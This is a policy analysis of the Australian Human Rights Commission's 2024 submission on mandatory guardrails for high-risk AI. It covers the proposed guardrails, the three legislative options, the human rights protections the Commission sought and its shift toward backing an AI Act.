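# The Australian Human Rights Commission's 2024 submission for an Australian AI Act

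## The Commission and the 2024 consultation on high-risk AI

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* is a submission to the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department) on how to regulate artificial intelligence, dated 4 October 2024. The Commission is Australia's independent human rights body. It mainly asked for an Australian AI Act, a single law for the whole economy with binding duties for organisations that build or use high-risk AI. High-risk AI means AI whose use could seriously harm people or their rights. The Commission also wanted stronger human rights protections within those duties, a ban on some uses of AI, and a new, independent AI Commissioner. The government later abandoned the proposed duties.

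The submission contains eight recommendations in about ten pages. It responds to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a much longer document (the Proposals Paper) that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had released for comment a month earlier. It also draws on the Australian Human Rights Commission's own past work, which nine of its 25 endnotes cite. On the submission's web page, *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024), dated 30 October, the Commission advises visitors to read the full submission for the context of the recommendations. But even the full submission makes little sense without the Proposals Paper and the Commission's earlier reports.

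### The Commission's powers, and the missing human rights act

The Commission is a statutory body, independent of the government, that leads the promotion and protection of human rights in Australia. It can investigate, publish and make recommendations, but it cannot make law, and ministers are free to ignore its recommendations. In 2024, the Commission complained that the government had not carried out most of its 2021 recommendations on technology.

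The Department does, however, read the Commission's advice. The Proposals Paper cited the Commission's 2023 submission on algorithmic bias (unfair results from an automated system, often learned from past data), on software that marked down women who applied for engineering jobs, and on the unequal effects of AI on particular groups. The Commission can give officials evidence and examples, but it cannot make them act.

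Australia has no national human rights act, which complicates basing an AI law on rights. As the Department acknowledged, federal human rights legislation deals largely with discrimination, particularly on the basis of age, disability, race or sex. Other protections are spread across employment law, administrative law and the treaties Australia has joined. European lawmakers could define high-risk AI partly by its effect on the rights in a single document, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers privacy and the protection of personal data among other things. If Australia's Parliament referred only to "human rights" in an AI law, companies could reasonably be unsure which rights it meant.

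The Commission said that any test for high-risk AI must refer expressly to both domestic human rights law and Australia's international obligations, as the Department's draft test already did. The Commission's broader remedy is a national human rights act, which it had proposed separately and which the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights supported in May 2024.

### The Human Rights and Technology Project

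Most of what the Commission asked for in 2024 grew out of its Human Rights and Technology Project, a three-year national investigation under Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow. The project ended with the *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (the 2021 Final Report). In its *Annual Report 2020–2021*, the Commission estimated that Santow engaged with 25,000 people at events, conferences and expert meetings, and described the resulting recommendations as "consensus-driven". This is the Commission's description of its own work, and the attendance figure does not measure how many of those people agreed.

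In the summary version, Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021), Santow among them, arranged 38 recommendations in four parts:

- Part A has one recommendation, a national strategy for new technologies with human rights at its centre.
- Part B has twenty, on the use of AI in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people.
- Part C has two, both on an AI Safety Commissioner, the office that the 2024 submission calls the AI Commissioner.
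- Part D has fifteen, on accessible technology for people with disability.

Part B, the core of the project's thinking on AI, proposes stricter rules for government than for business. A federal agency would have to assess the effect on human rights before using AI to make administrative decisions. It would also have to be able to give reasons for each decision, and the person affected could take the decision to an independent tribunal. Companies would have to tell people when AI materially contributed to a significant decision about them, but would only be encouraged to carry out the human rights assessment. None of the 38 recommendations is for a single AI Act, which the Commission later came to support.

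In its 2024 submission, the Commission described all 38 recommendations as measures to ensure that AI is developed and deployed ethically, and it cited the government's failure to adopt most of them as evidence of delay. The fifteen in Part D, however, concern things like television captions, audio description and cheaper broadband. These may well be overdue, but the failure to adopt them is weak evidence of delay on AI. The Commission did not give a separate tally for the recommendations that deal with AI.

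### From discussion paper to Proposals Paper

The government began its own process two years after the 2021 Final Report. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the Department opened its first consultation on 1 June 2023. The Department received over 500 submissions on its discussion paper, including one from the Commission. More than a fifth of the submissions came from individuals.

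The government gave its interim response on 17 January 2024. *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, by the law firm Mallesons, explains that ministers accepted that existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks of AI and decided against relying on voluntary commitments alone. They put off deciding whether to amend existing laws or take another approach. A temporary group of experts in AI, law and governance then helped the Department develop a set of binding duties.

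The Proposals Paper followed on 5 September 2024. The Minister for Industry and Science announced it in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (Husic, 2024), together with a Voluntary AI Safety Standard that businesses could use immediately. The public had until 5 pm on 4 October to respond, and the Commission's submission is dated that day.

### What would have counted as high-risk

The Department wanted most uses of AI to continue unimpeded, and gave parcel delivery, weather monitoring and traffic flow as examples. Its binding duties, which it called guardrails, would apply only to high-risk AI. A system could count as high-risk in two ways.

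One was through its use. An organisation would consider what it intended to do with a system, and what others might foreseeably do with it, against six principles. Five of them name things that AI might damage:

- a person's rights under Australian human rights law and Australia's international obligations
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, reputation or something of similar weight
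- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, environment and rule of law as a whole

The sixth factor is the severity and extent of the damage, which largely determines whether a use is high-risk. The Department explained that software for deciding whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk because it can deprive people of work and discriminate against whole groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. Facial recognition could fall into either category, depending on whether it is used to unlock a phone or to decide who may have a government service.

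The Department had not decided whether principles were enough or whether the law should also list particular uses, as the EU had done and Canada was proposing to do. With a list, businesses can more easily see whether the rules apply to them, but harmless software can be caught because it belongs to a listed field. Principles adapt better to new technology but leave each organisation to judge its own case. This worried the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services and consumer credit. ASIC's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that shapes one significant part of a decision on creditworthiness but does not determine the outcome. ASIC argued that without objective thresholds, it is hard to tell when such a system becomes high-risk. The Human Rights Commission preferred to combine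 principles with a list.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can be used or adapted for many purposes, so nobody can foresee all their risks. The Department therefore proposed to treat all of them as high-risk and apply the guardrails to them, whatever their use. This was closer to Canada's bill than to the EU's AI Act, which puts some duties on all general-purpose models and further duties only on those that pose "systemic risk". The Department still invited views on narrower tests, such as a threshold of computing power or advice from a scientific panel.

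The Commission did not respond to this part of the paper. More surprisingly for a human rights body, it also did not answer the Department's two questions about First Nations people, one on how the principles could better capture harms to them and one on how the guardrails could respect their knowledge and cultural protocols.

### The ten guardrails

The duties would fall on developers, who design, build, train or adapt AI, and on deployers, who supply or use it to provide a product or service. People who merely use the product would have no new obligations. For high-risk AI, the Department proposed that these organisations must:

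1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the law
2. run a risk management process to identify and reduce risks
3. protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards
5. make sure that humans can oversee the system and step in
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content
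7. give people affected by the system a way to challenge its use or results
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance
10. undergo an assessment that certifies compliance with the other guardrails

Most of this work comes before anyone has been harmed, as the Department intended. It considered that existing laws focus on harm after it occurs, while AI can quickly spread a fault across many sectors. A system would therefore need to be certified before it reached the market, and again after any change that significantly affected its compliance. The Department had not decided who would certify systems. It mentioned developers themselves, third parties, and government bodies or regulators, which would provide very different levels of scrutiny. The Commission thought the guardrails were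 promising overall but sought changes to the second and seventh.

### Three ways to make them law

The Department offered three legal options, all of which could apply the same ten guardrails to the same software. A loan decision illustrates where they differ.

A bank might, for example, buy an AI model from a software company and use it to score credit applicants. The EU lists the evaluation of creditworthiness among its high-risk uses, and ASIC wanted similar clarity in Australia because credit scoring by AI may discriminate unfairly and shut people out of finance. The guardrails would add to the bank's existing duties as a credit licensee, which include providing its services efficiently, honestly and fairly, handling complaints internally to a set standard, and belonging to an external complaints scheme.

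**Option 1** was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Officials would work out which guardrails the consumer credit legislation lacked, and Parliament would add them where necessary. ASIC would enforce them with its existing powers, so the bank would be dealing with a familiar regulator and a familiar law. The software company might not be covered, because many existing laws bind businesses that use AI but not those that develop it, as the Department conceded. A hospital or employer with a similar scoring tool would also have to wait for its own sector's amendments, which might define high-risk AI differently or arrive years later.

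**Option 2** was a framework law. Parliament would put the definitions and guardrails in a single law, but that law would bind nobody by itself. It would apply to the bank only after Parliament had amended the credit legislation to refer to it. ASIC would then enforce the new duties using the penalties in credit law. The bank, the hospital and the employer would share one definition of high-risk AI. The software company could still be left out, because the framework would cover only those already covered by the older laws that refer to it.

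**Option 3** was the AI Act that the Commission supported. Its duties would be enforceable in their own right against both the bank as deployer and the software company as developer. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would oversee them. ASIC might keep oversight of the lending model, because the Department was considering letting credit law take precedence where it already met or exceeded the standard of a guardrail, much as Canada's bill left medical devices to existing legislation. If this arrangement were poorly drafted, the bank would answer to two regulators about the same model, with overlapping duties and no clear boundary between them. The Department listed this kind of duplication as the option's main risk.

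The consultation drew over 300 submissions, and according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*, most submitters agreed to publication. *Time-Consuming and Costly* (Swan, 2024), an article in *The Sydney Morning Herald*, reported that Husic was about to release 256 of them on 16 October. Husic told the paper that support for regulating high-risk AI was overwhelming but that the submissions were divided over how to do it.

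## The human rights protections the Commission asked for

The Australian Human Rights Commission's first five recommendations concern which uses of AI the law should cover and what it should protect, and they would make sense under any of the three legal options. The Commission's main example of high-risk AI was hiring, and a hypothetical case shows what each recommendation would change. A woman applies for a job as a software engineer. The employer has bought a tool that scores CVs by how closely they resemble those of its existing engineers, most of whom are men. Her score falls below the cut-off, and within minutes she receives a standard rejection email.

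### What the applicant would have to prove

The tool can disadvantage her even if it isn't given her sex. *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020) explains that software can infer a characteristic from other information that correlates with it, which in a CV might be a career break or membership of a women's team. The paper, which the Commission produced with four partner organisations, traces unequal results to three sources, all of which could affect the hiring tool: existing social inequality, poor or unrepresentative data, and the design of the system.

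In the paper, the researchers simulated an electricity retailer rather than a hiring tool. The retailer used AI to decide which customers to offer a competitive contract, and the researchers invented the data so that they could control which biases were present. They then compared groups on three measures of fairness. Applied to hiring, these would show whether men and women pass the screening at the same rate, whether suitable men and suitable women pass at the same rate, and whether the men and women who pass are equally likely to be suitable. An employer with records on all its applicants could start to work these out, but a rejected applicant could not, because she knows only her own result.

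She could claim direct discrimination if the employer treated her less favourably because of her sex, or indirect discrimination if an unreasonable rule that applied to everyone disadvantages women. To prove either claim, she needs to know what the tool measured or how it treated other people. Farthing and colleagues warned in the 2021 Final Report that without reasons for an AI-informed decision, it may be impossible to tell whether the decision was discriminatory.

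In 2024, the Commission said that opaque AI could impose an "unattainable burden of proof" on people seeking a remedy under the Fair Work Act or federal discrimination law. It overlooked some help that the law already gives. If a job applicant alleges that an employer rejected her because of her sex, which the Fair Work Act 2009 forbids, she is presumed to be right under section 361 unless the employer proves otherwise. Under the Sex Discrimination Act 1984, an employer that defends a rule as reasonable must also prove that it is. The applicant's main difficulty is that she must first suspect the AI tool and, for indirect discrimination, show that it disadvantages women, even though the employer or its supplier holds the evidence. The recruiters may also truthfully say that none of them considered her sex.

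The Commission's argument about the Fair Work Act comes from *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its submission to the Department's first consultation, and originally concerned dismissal. When a worker claims unfair dismissal, the workplace tribunal considers whether the employer had a valid reason, told the worker what it was and let the worker respond. An employer that cannot explain its software will struggle on all of these points. But a job applicant cannot claim unfair dismissal, because she never had the job. The Commission extended the argument to hiring in one sentence and did not specify which part of the Act it meant.

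### Recommendation 1: prevention, centred on human rights

The Commission first asked for a "risk-based and preventative approach" centred on human rights. It argued that regulators should consider the full range of rights and that a rights-based law would fit with other jurisdictions' laws. It also argued that rights develop over time, citing the right to a clean and healthy environment, which the United Nations recognised in 2021 and 2022.

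The submission gives no separate argument for prevention, although the Commission had made one before. Farthing and colleagues devoted a chapter to measures meant to prevent human rights violations, such as design standards, supervised trials and human rights impact assessments. Lattimore and colleagues likewise wanted companies to test for bias before using a system on real people. Prevention is much better for the applicant than a right to sue. If the supplier had compared the scores of equally qualified men and women before selling the tool, it could have found the fault without anyone losing a job opportunity.

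Companies that must do this testing need to know which rights to test for, which is difficult if the set of rights keeps evolving. In its submission to the same consultation, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed defining human rights as the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011 does, by reference to the seven core treaties that Australia has joined. This would give companies a fixed, usable list without requiring a national human rights act.

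Santow, the former Human Rights Commissioner, co-directs the institute, and he and Farthing helped write its submission, so the institute's agreement with the Commission is not independent support. Still, the institute developed several points that the Commission covered in only a sentence or two.

### Recommendation 2: principles and an open list

The Commission wanted the law to define high-risk AI using both principles, for flexibility, and a list, for clarity. The list would not be exhaustive, so a use missing from it could still be high-risk under the principles.

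The only uses the Commission named for the high-risk list were decisions on hiring, promotion and dismissal. It reasoned that biased software can discriminate unintentionally and that rejected people cannot find out why they were rejected. These concerns also come from the 2023 submission, which discusses an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to prefer men because it was trained on the CVs of a mostly male workforce. In 2023, the Commission asked for guidance on hiring software and a restriction on AI-informed dismissals. Listing hiring and dismissal decisions as high-risk would go further, because all ten guardrails would then apply.

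With such a list, the applicant's employer could not simply judge its own tool to be low-risk. But it might still argue that the tool only ranks candidates and a recruiter makes the decision, because the Commission's wording refers to systems used "to make" employment decisions. The 2020 paper's definition is better because it covers any system that materially uses AI in reaching a decision, even if a person makes the final decision.

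The Human Technology Institute also wanted to name contexts such as employment, but only as signs of high risk that other facts could outweigh. It compared software that manages a hospital's stationery with software that matches supermarket customers' faces to their social media profiles. A list based on sectors would include the stationery software and could miss the face-matching software. This is a good argument against listing all of "health" or "employment", but a weaker one against the Commission's narrower entry. Software that books interview rooms is used in hiring without influencing who gets the job. The institute also suggested letting companies ask a regulator to review their own risk assessments, which would help with borderline tools.

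### Recommendation 3: uses that the law should prohibit

The Commission asked for the law to prohibit a category of AI uses with unacceptable risk. It pointed to the EU's AI Act and discussed three examples: facial recognition, sexual deepfakes and social scoring. It did not propose a test for deciding what else belongs in the category, but the Human Technology Institute proposed one that would let a minister prohibit a system or technology that restricted human rights without justification.

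#### Facial recognition

The Commission placed facial recognition under the heading of unacceptable risk, but it asked only for a moratorium on some uses. The moratorium would cover its use in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, or with a high risk to human rights, and would last until Parliament passed a specific law. This is much weaker than a permanent ban, because people could still unlock their phones with their faces and the eventual law could allow the police to use the technology under conditions.

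The request repeats recommendations 19 and 20 of the 2021 Final Report almost exactly. Recommendation 19 is for federal, state and territory laws on facial recognition and other biometric technology, which identifies or analyses people by their physical characteristics. Recommendation 20 is for a moratorium until those laws take effect. According to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition*, the Commission first called for a moratorium in December 2019 and regarded policing, social security and banking as high-risk areas.

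In the 2021 report, which gives the fuller reasoning, Farthing and colleagues distinguished between one-to-one systems, which check that a person is who they claim to be, and one-to-many systems, which search for a face in a database. One-to-many searches are more prone to error, and the errors disproportionately affect women and people with darker skin. During trials by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019, officers stopped 22 people after the software reported a match, and 14 of them had been misidentified. Farthing and colleagues also warned that widespread cameras could gradually create mass surveillance, even if the software became accurate.

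Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Commonwealth Bank argued that even a limited moratorium on facial recognition would create uncertainty or slow down useful technology. The Commission accepted that some uses are valuable. Its 2023 submission describes how police in Delhi used facial recognition in 2018 to reunite nearly 3,000 missing children with their families in four days. In 2020, the Indian government used the same technology to help arrest protesters. The Commission therefore concluded that facial recognition posed an unacceptable risk "without regulation". This qualification explains why it wanted both a pause and a law. The 2024 submission replaces it with only the word "currently".

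The Commission gave in-principle support to the Human Technology Institute's Model Law, which would classify each use of AI by its risk, prohibit some uses and allow others with safeguards. The institute gave the example of software that claims to read emotions from a face, which it considered unjustifiable in decisions that significantly affect people. The 2021 report had also endorsed Council of Europe guidelines that would prohibit linking such software to hiring, and the EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work. The Commission did not mention emotion recognition in 2024, though it would have been an obvious candidate for the prohibited list if the employer had scored the applicant's facial expressions in a video interview.

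#### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic but false image, video or recording of a real person. In 2023, the Commission asked for detection tools, public education and a review of possible gaps in the law. By October 2024, it wanted sexual deepfakes on the prohibited list, to match what it described as a new federal ban on creating and sharing them.

The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024, which had taken effect a month earlier, makes it a crime to send sexual material depicting an adult over the internet or phone network without that person's consent. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. Someone who makes a deepfake and never sends it commits neither offence, so the Commission was wrong to say that the Act criminalises creation as well as transmission.

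The mistake weakens the argument that a prohibited category would merely reflect existing criminal law, because the category would have to go further than that law to cover the creation of sexual deepfakes. The Commission also left consent out of its definition of sexual deepfakes, although the offences depend on it. A useful ban in an AI law might apply to companies that supply software for making non-consensual sexual images, since the criminal offences for sending such images do not directly target these companies. But the Commission asked for a ban on the "use" of the material and did not discuss suppliers.

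#### Social scoring

The Commission's last example was mass surveillance used to score people on their personal, financial and political conduct. It objected that this invades privacy, discourages free expression and makes decisions hard to dispute. In 2021 and 2023 it had raised a related concern called the "mosaic effect", in which small pieces of data that are harmless on their own can together reveal a person's health, beliefs or habits.

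The Commission compared its proposal to the EU's ban but described that ban too broadly, as covering AI that evaluates people on their social behaviour or personality. A ban that broad would forbid computerised personality tests for job applicants. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids social scores only if they lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. An Australian ban would need similar limits to distinguish social scoring from ordinary credit scoring, which the EU permits but treats as high-risk. A tool that rejected a job applicant for her political posts and unpaid fines would be much closer to what the Commission feared than one that compared her CV with other applicants'.

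### Recommendation 4: a duty to justify limits on rights

The Department already expected organisations managing risk under guardrail two to consider effects on people, community groups and society. The Commission wanted the guardrail to mention human rights explicitly, because none of the ten guardrails required high-risk AI to comply with human rights obligations.

The more demanding part of the proposal appears in the paragraph before the recommendation, not in the recommendation itself. The Commission said there that developers and deployers should have to justify any limit their product may place on human rights, for example by showing that the public interest outweighs the harm to individuals. It did not explain further. This would be a considerable change from 2021, when the Commission wanted only to encourage companies to assess their impact on human rights.

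It is unclear how the applicant's employer would use the Commission's test. The employer wants to hire good engineers quickly and cheaply, which is a legitimate but private interest. The Commission also did not say how much public benefit would outweigh a given harm, or who would check the employer's answer.

The Human Technology Institute set out the established test in international law, under which a limit on a right must be lawful and proportionate. The institute did not propose it as a duty under guardrail two. It wanted the test to help decide whether a system was high-risk in the first place. But the questions could be put to the employer too:

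- **Purpose:** Is the employer pursuing something legitimate, such as sorting more applications than its staff can read?
- **Connection:** Does it have evidence that a high score predicts good work, rather than just resemblance to current staff?
- **Necessity:** Could it use a less harmful method, such as a skills test?
- **Extent:** How many suitable women does the tool reject, and does it affect some groups of women more than others?
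- **Safeguards:** Can a rejected applicant ask a person to look at her application again?

A company could answer these questions if it had tested the tool properly, so the duty is workable in principle. But a small employer would depend on its supplier for much of the evidence. The institute noticed this problem and suggested giving deployers access to the developer's risk management work.

The law would need two limits that the Commission did not mention. As the institute pointed out, no public interest can justify restricting absolute rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery. An employer also should not be able to excuse unlawful discrimination by writing a justification for it.

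### Recommendation 5: information that people can understand

Under guardrail seven, organisations would have to give people "sufficient information" to challenge an AI system. The Commission also wanted the information to be understandable and accessible. For example, a page of technical detail about a hiring model would not help a woman contest her rejection for an engineering job. A plain statement that the tool compares CVs with those of current engineers might help, because she could see how it could disadvantage women.

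This is a sensible request but a modest one compared with the Commission's earlier proposals. In 2021, it considered a general right to reasons for AI-informed decisions by companies and decided against it. Businesses had objected that some systems were too complex to explain, that explanations could reveal personal or commercial information, and that companies generally do not owe people reasons for decisions made without AI. Farthing and colleagues accepted that there were real technical and commercial obstacles. They recommended three other measures for the private sector:

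- **Notice:** Companies would have to disclose AI's part in significant decisions to the people affected.
- **Liability:** The law would presume that the company responsible for a decision was legally liable for it, even if software made the decision. The company could rebut this presumption.
- **Adverse inference:** If a company could not obey a court's or regulator's order to produce information because of the technology it had chosen, the court or regulator could draw a conclusion against it.

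In 2023, the Commission repeated all three and moved closer to a right to reasons, which it called "more pressing than ever". It wanted developers to build explanations into any AI product that significantly affects people, and to give buyers clear instructions for producing reasons.

These measures would help the applicant much more than recommendation 5. With notice, she would know there was a tool to question. The presumption of liability would stop the employer from sending her to the supplier. The adverse inference would help most with proof, because a court could count it against the employer if the employer could not show how the tool had scored her. The Commission described the problem of proof twice in its 2024 submission but asked for neither the presumption nor the adverse inference. Notice was already in guardrail six, which may be why the Commission did not ask for it.

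The Human Technology Institute kept more of the earlier programme. It asked for the presumption of liability, and for developers and deployers to be able to explain significant decisions. It also proposed a "piggy-back" provision that would let someone with an existing legal claim use a breach of the guardrails to support it. The applicant could then argue in a discrimination case that the employer had never tested the tool on women's CVs. The institute was wary of letting people sue over a breach alone, because a company can skip a required test without harming anyone.

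### What the law requires now

None of the guardrails became binding, so the employer has no general duty to tell the applicant that software rejected her or to give her reasons. Discrimination law and the Fair Work Act still apply, but she would face the difficulties of proof described above. Under the Privacy Act 1988, she can ask for the personal information the employer holds about her, which may include her score. But a private employer can refuse if giving her access would reveal evaluative information from a commercially sensitive decision-making process.

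A new disclosure rule under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 starts on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation uses personal information in a computer program that makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it, if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation's privacy policy must state the kinds of personal information these programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to in this way.

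The Privacy Act's examples of significant decisions concern government benefits, contracts and access to important services. They do not include hiring, but the Act's general wording is broad enough that it might cover an employer's screening tool. The Act does not apply to most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less.

The rule gives the applicant much less than the individual notice the Commission recommended in 2021 and 2023. If she finds and reads the privacy policy, she may learn that the company uses software to screen CVs. The company does not have to tell her that the software screened her CV, what score it gave her or whether it rejects more women than men.

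## Why the Commission chose a single AI Act

In its sixth recommendation, the Australian Human Rights Commission asked the government to pursue Option 3 and introduce an Artificial Intelligence Act. The Commission said that every option had benefits and limitations but didn't specify them. Its argument, which takes two sentences and an endnote, gives one reason for the choice, that AI governance needs a consistent approach.

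The endnote cites page 33 of the Commission's 2023 submission, which contains a different argument for an AI Act. There, the Commission wanted a new law to cover the risks that remained after governments had reviewed and updated their existing laws, and it did not mention consistency. By October 2024, the Commission had dropped the condition that existing laws be reviewed and updated first.

The Commission wrote more about the limits of an Act than about its advantages. It called an Act "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" and said that urgent reforms should not wait for it. It cited as an example the criminal law on sexual deepfakes, which Parliament passed within three months of its introduction. A law covering every high-risk use of AI would take much longer. The Commission wanted an AI Act in addition to changes in existing laws.

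### How the Commission's view changed

In the 2021 Final Report, Farthing and colleagues generally opposed laws that regulate AI itself. They gave three reasons:

- AI has almost limitless uses, so it would be very hard to find legal principles that suit all of them.
- The term "AI" has no settled meaning, so a law about it may not be precise enough for people to follow or enforce.
- What matters to people is mainly how organisations use a technology, and a law that allows only one technology or method for a task can stifle innovation unnecessarily.

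Farthing and colleagues preferred to regulate outcomes. For example, a law might require a certain kind of decision to be procedurally fair without telling the decision maker how to achieve this. Lawyers call such rules technology-neutral because they apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Farthing and colleagues wanted governments to start by applying existing laws more effectively. But they thought uses of AI that seriously threaten human rights, such as facial recognition in policing, needed direct and urgent regulation.

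By July 2023, the Commission supported both an AI-specific law and reform of existing laws. It recommended that federal, state and territory governments urgently review their legislation, and that a new law address the risks this legislation did not sufficiently cover. It also said that the new law should not duplicate existing rules, and that the body overseeing it should also oversee the reviews. In *Australia Needs AI Regulation*, on its website, the Commission took the stricter position that an AI Act should be introduced only for gaps that existing legislation could not address. The news site InnovationAus headlined its story *AI Act needed to protect human rights*, although the reporter, Joseph Brookes, explained that the Commission wanted the review first.

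The Commission was still cautious in May 2024. *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), its advice to a Senate committee, recommended strengthening existing legislation and then introducing an AI-specific law "if necessary". The Commission said this would build on Australia's technology-neutral approach while taking account of experience with the EU's AI Act. Less than five months later, it recommended an AI Act without requiring a review first or repeating the warning about duplication.

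None of these documents explains the change. The Commission probably changed its position because the Department had changed its question. In 2023 the Department had asked an open question about how to regulate AI, and by September 2024 it was asking how to make its guardrails binding. The Commission could reasonably have decided that the Department had now found the gaps in existing legislation. But it did not say so, and the Proposals Paper was not the review of federal, state and territory legislation that the Commission had requested. A change of leadership does not explain the shift, because Lorraine Finlay was already Human Rights Commissioner in 2023.

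After an economic roundtable in August 2025, Treasurer Jim Chalmers announced a gap analysis to find out whether existing laws were enough. The same month, Finlay wrote in *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business* that the need for a gap analysis "must not become an excuse for inaction". Right Now's *Lawyers blast government delay to AI regulation* reported that Finlay was dismayed by the further delay.

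This was awkward because the Commission had recommended such a review two years earlier. But it had asked for an urgent review, and Finlay could fairly object that the government was only now starting it. Her claim that the Commission had "consistently called" for a legislative framework is less convincing, because she leaves out the conditions the Commission attached in 2023 and May 2024, and its general opposition to AI-specific law in 2021.

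The Commission has since put less emphasis on an Act. In its fact sheet *Technology* (2026), it still asks for mandatory, risk-based guardrails, but an AI Act is not among the measures it lists. Its priority is for the government to carry out the recommendations of the 2021 Final Report, which do not include an AI Act, and those of a later report on neurotechnology.

### A fuller case, reconstructed from the 2023 submission

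The Commission never set out a full argument for Option 3. The reconstruction below connects points from its 2023 submission in a way the Commission did not.

Australian law deals separately with privacy, discrimination, employment and other subjects, but a single AI product can affect all of them. A company might sell much the same ranking software to employers, insurers and universities. If the software is biased, the people it harms must rely on different laws, some of which may not suit the case. The Commission said that discrimination law is difficult to apply to complex automated systems, and that it may be unclear who is liable when an algorithm discriminates. It also warned that existing laws might not cover some harms, even if governments updated them all.

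Some problems are also easiest to solve when a product is designed. For example, the Commission wanted developers to build in explanations. An employer that buys a hiring tool usually cannot rebuild it to explain its results, so a law that binds only the employer puts the duty on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the two that should have it.

Option 3 would bind developers directly, without waiting for Parliament to amend other laws, which is a much better argument for it than consistency. A framework law under Option 2 would also have given every sector the same definitions and guardrails, so consistency counts against Option 1 but does not decide between Options 2 and 3. ASIC preferred Options 1 and 2 but accepted that Option 3 might regulate AI supply chains more efficiently.

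The Human Technology Institute thought that either Option 2 or Option 3 could work if drafted carefully. Santow and Farthing, who co-wrote its submission, had therefore also become more open to a law about AI since 2021. They noted that most Australian laws are technology-neutral but that this is only the default. They also suggested answering one of the 2021 objections by copying the definition of AI from a leading jurisdiction such as the EU.

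The other 2021 objections are also weaker against the Department's proposal than against AI laws in general. The guardrails would apply mainly to high-risk uses, so they would not have to suit every use of AI. They would mostly require organisations to test, monitor and explain their systems, rather than adopt a particular technology. The Commission could have explained its change of view by making these points in a paragraph.

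### The objections to Option 3

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, made the strongest case against a single Act. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) proposed that the government first ask whether existing rules deal with a risk, then whether amending them would be enough, and only then consider new rules. The Productivity Commission said this approach ruled out Option 3, the single Act. It saw advantages in Option 1 and was willing to consider Option 2 if that would be more consistent and easier to amend. The Human Rights Commission had given similar advice in 2023 and May 2024.

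It mainly argued that laws should target harmful outcomes and hold every technology to the same standard. It wanted governments to compare AI with the realistic alternative. They would judge a self-driving car against a competent human driver, not a world without road deaths, and a hiring tool against the recruiters it replaces. If those recruiters are more biased than the tool, rules that discourage its use could make hiring less fair.

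The Human Rights Commission could reply that nobody can make this comparison without evidence of how the tool performs, and that the guardrails would require companies to collect some of that evidence. It could also point out that all three options would apply the same guardrails to AI, so if special rules for AI are a mistake, putting them in credit or employment law would be a mistake too. The Productivity Commission itself said that responsibility should fall on those who can control a risk and that developers influence the quality of AI much more than users do, which supports a law that covers developers.

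The Productivity Commission was more persuasive about drafting. It argued that courts would have to decide what a new Act covered, and that a ruling in competition law might not apply easily to healthcare. It expected a new Act to create more uncertainty than rules that courts had already tested. The best reply is that courts have mostly tested those rules on human decisions, so how they apply to AI is uncertain too. But the Human Rights Commission did not suggest how to draft an Act that would work across so many fields.

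#### Overlap with existing laws

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and access to government information, supported Option 2. It did not disagree with the Human Rights Commission about using rights to define high-risk AI, but it was concerned that an AI Act and a new regulator would duplicate existing work. Guardrail three, on data and security, substantially overlaps with Privacy Act duties to keep personal information accurate and secure. The OAIC suggested that amendments or binding codes under that Act could include many of the guardrails' requirements.

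Privacy law overlaps with the proposed Act but does not address many of the Human Rights Commission's concerns. An employer could hold accurate information about every applicant, store it securely, and still use a tool that unfairly rejects women. Privacy law would not necessarily require the employer to test for this. For the duties that overlap, the Commission could have endorsed the Department's idea that existing laws should take precedence where they are adequate. This would also have restored the Commission's earlier condition about duplication.

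The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology businesses, supported a narrow version of Option 2, with principles in the framework and details in technical standards. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), it called Option 3 too heavy-handed and warned that it could override existing laws. One of its examples was the deepfake law that the Commission had praised. The association thought such reforms made a single Act less suitable, while the Commission thought Australia needed both the reforms and an Act.

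The association's strongest argument was that detailed rules about technology go out of date. It criticised the EU for treating computing power above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) as a sign of risk in general-purpose models. Computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and more efficient training could make the threshold less useful. But the European Commission can change the threshold under the EU's AI Act, and an Australian Act could leave similar details to regulations. The association also claimed that the EU's definition of AI could include Excel's automatic sum function. This is a poor example, because under the EU's Act the definition should not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

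#### Rules without clear aims

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, chose none of the three options. In its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, it asks the government to set objectives for each sector before imposing guardrails. Tests might look for discrimination in criminal justice and for reliability in a power network, so without clear objectives, companies required to test their AI could spend money on generic tests that miss the main danger.

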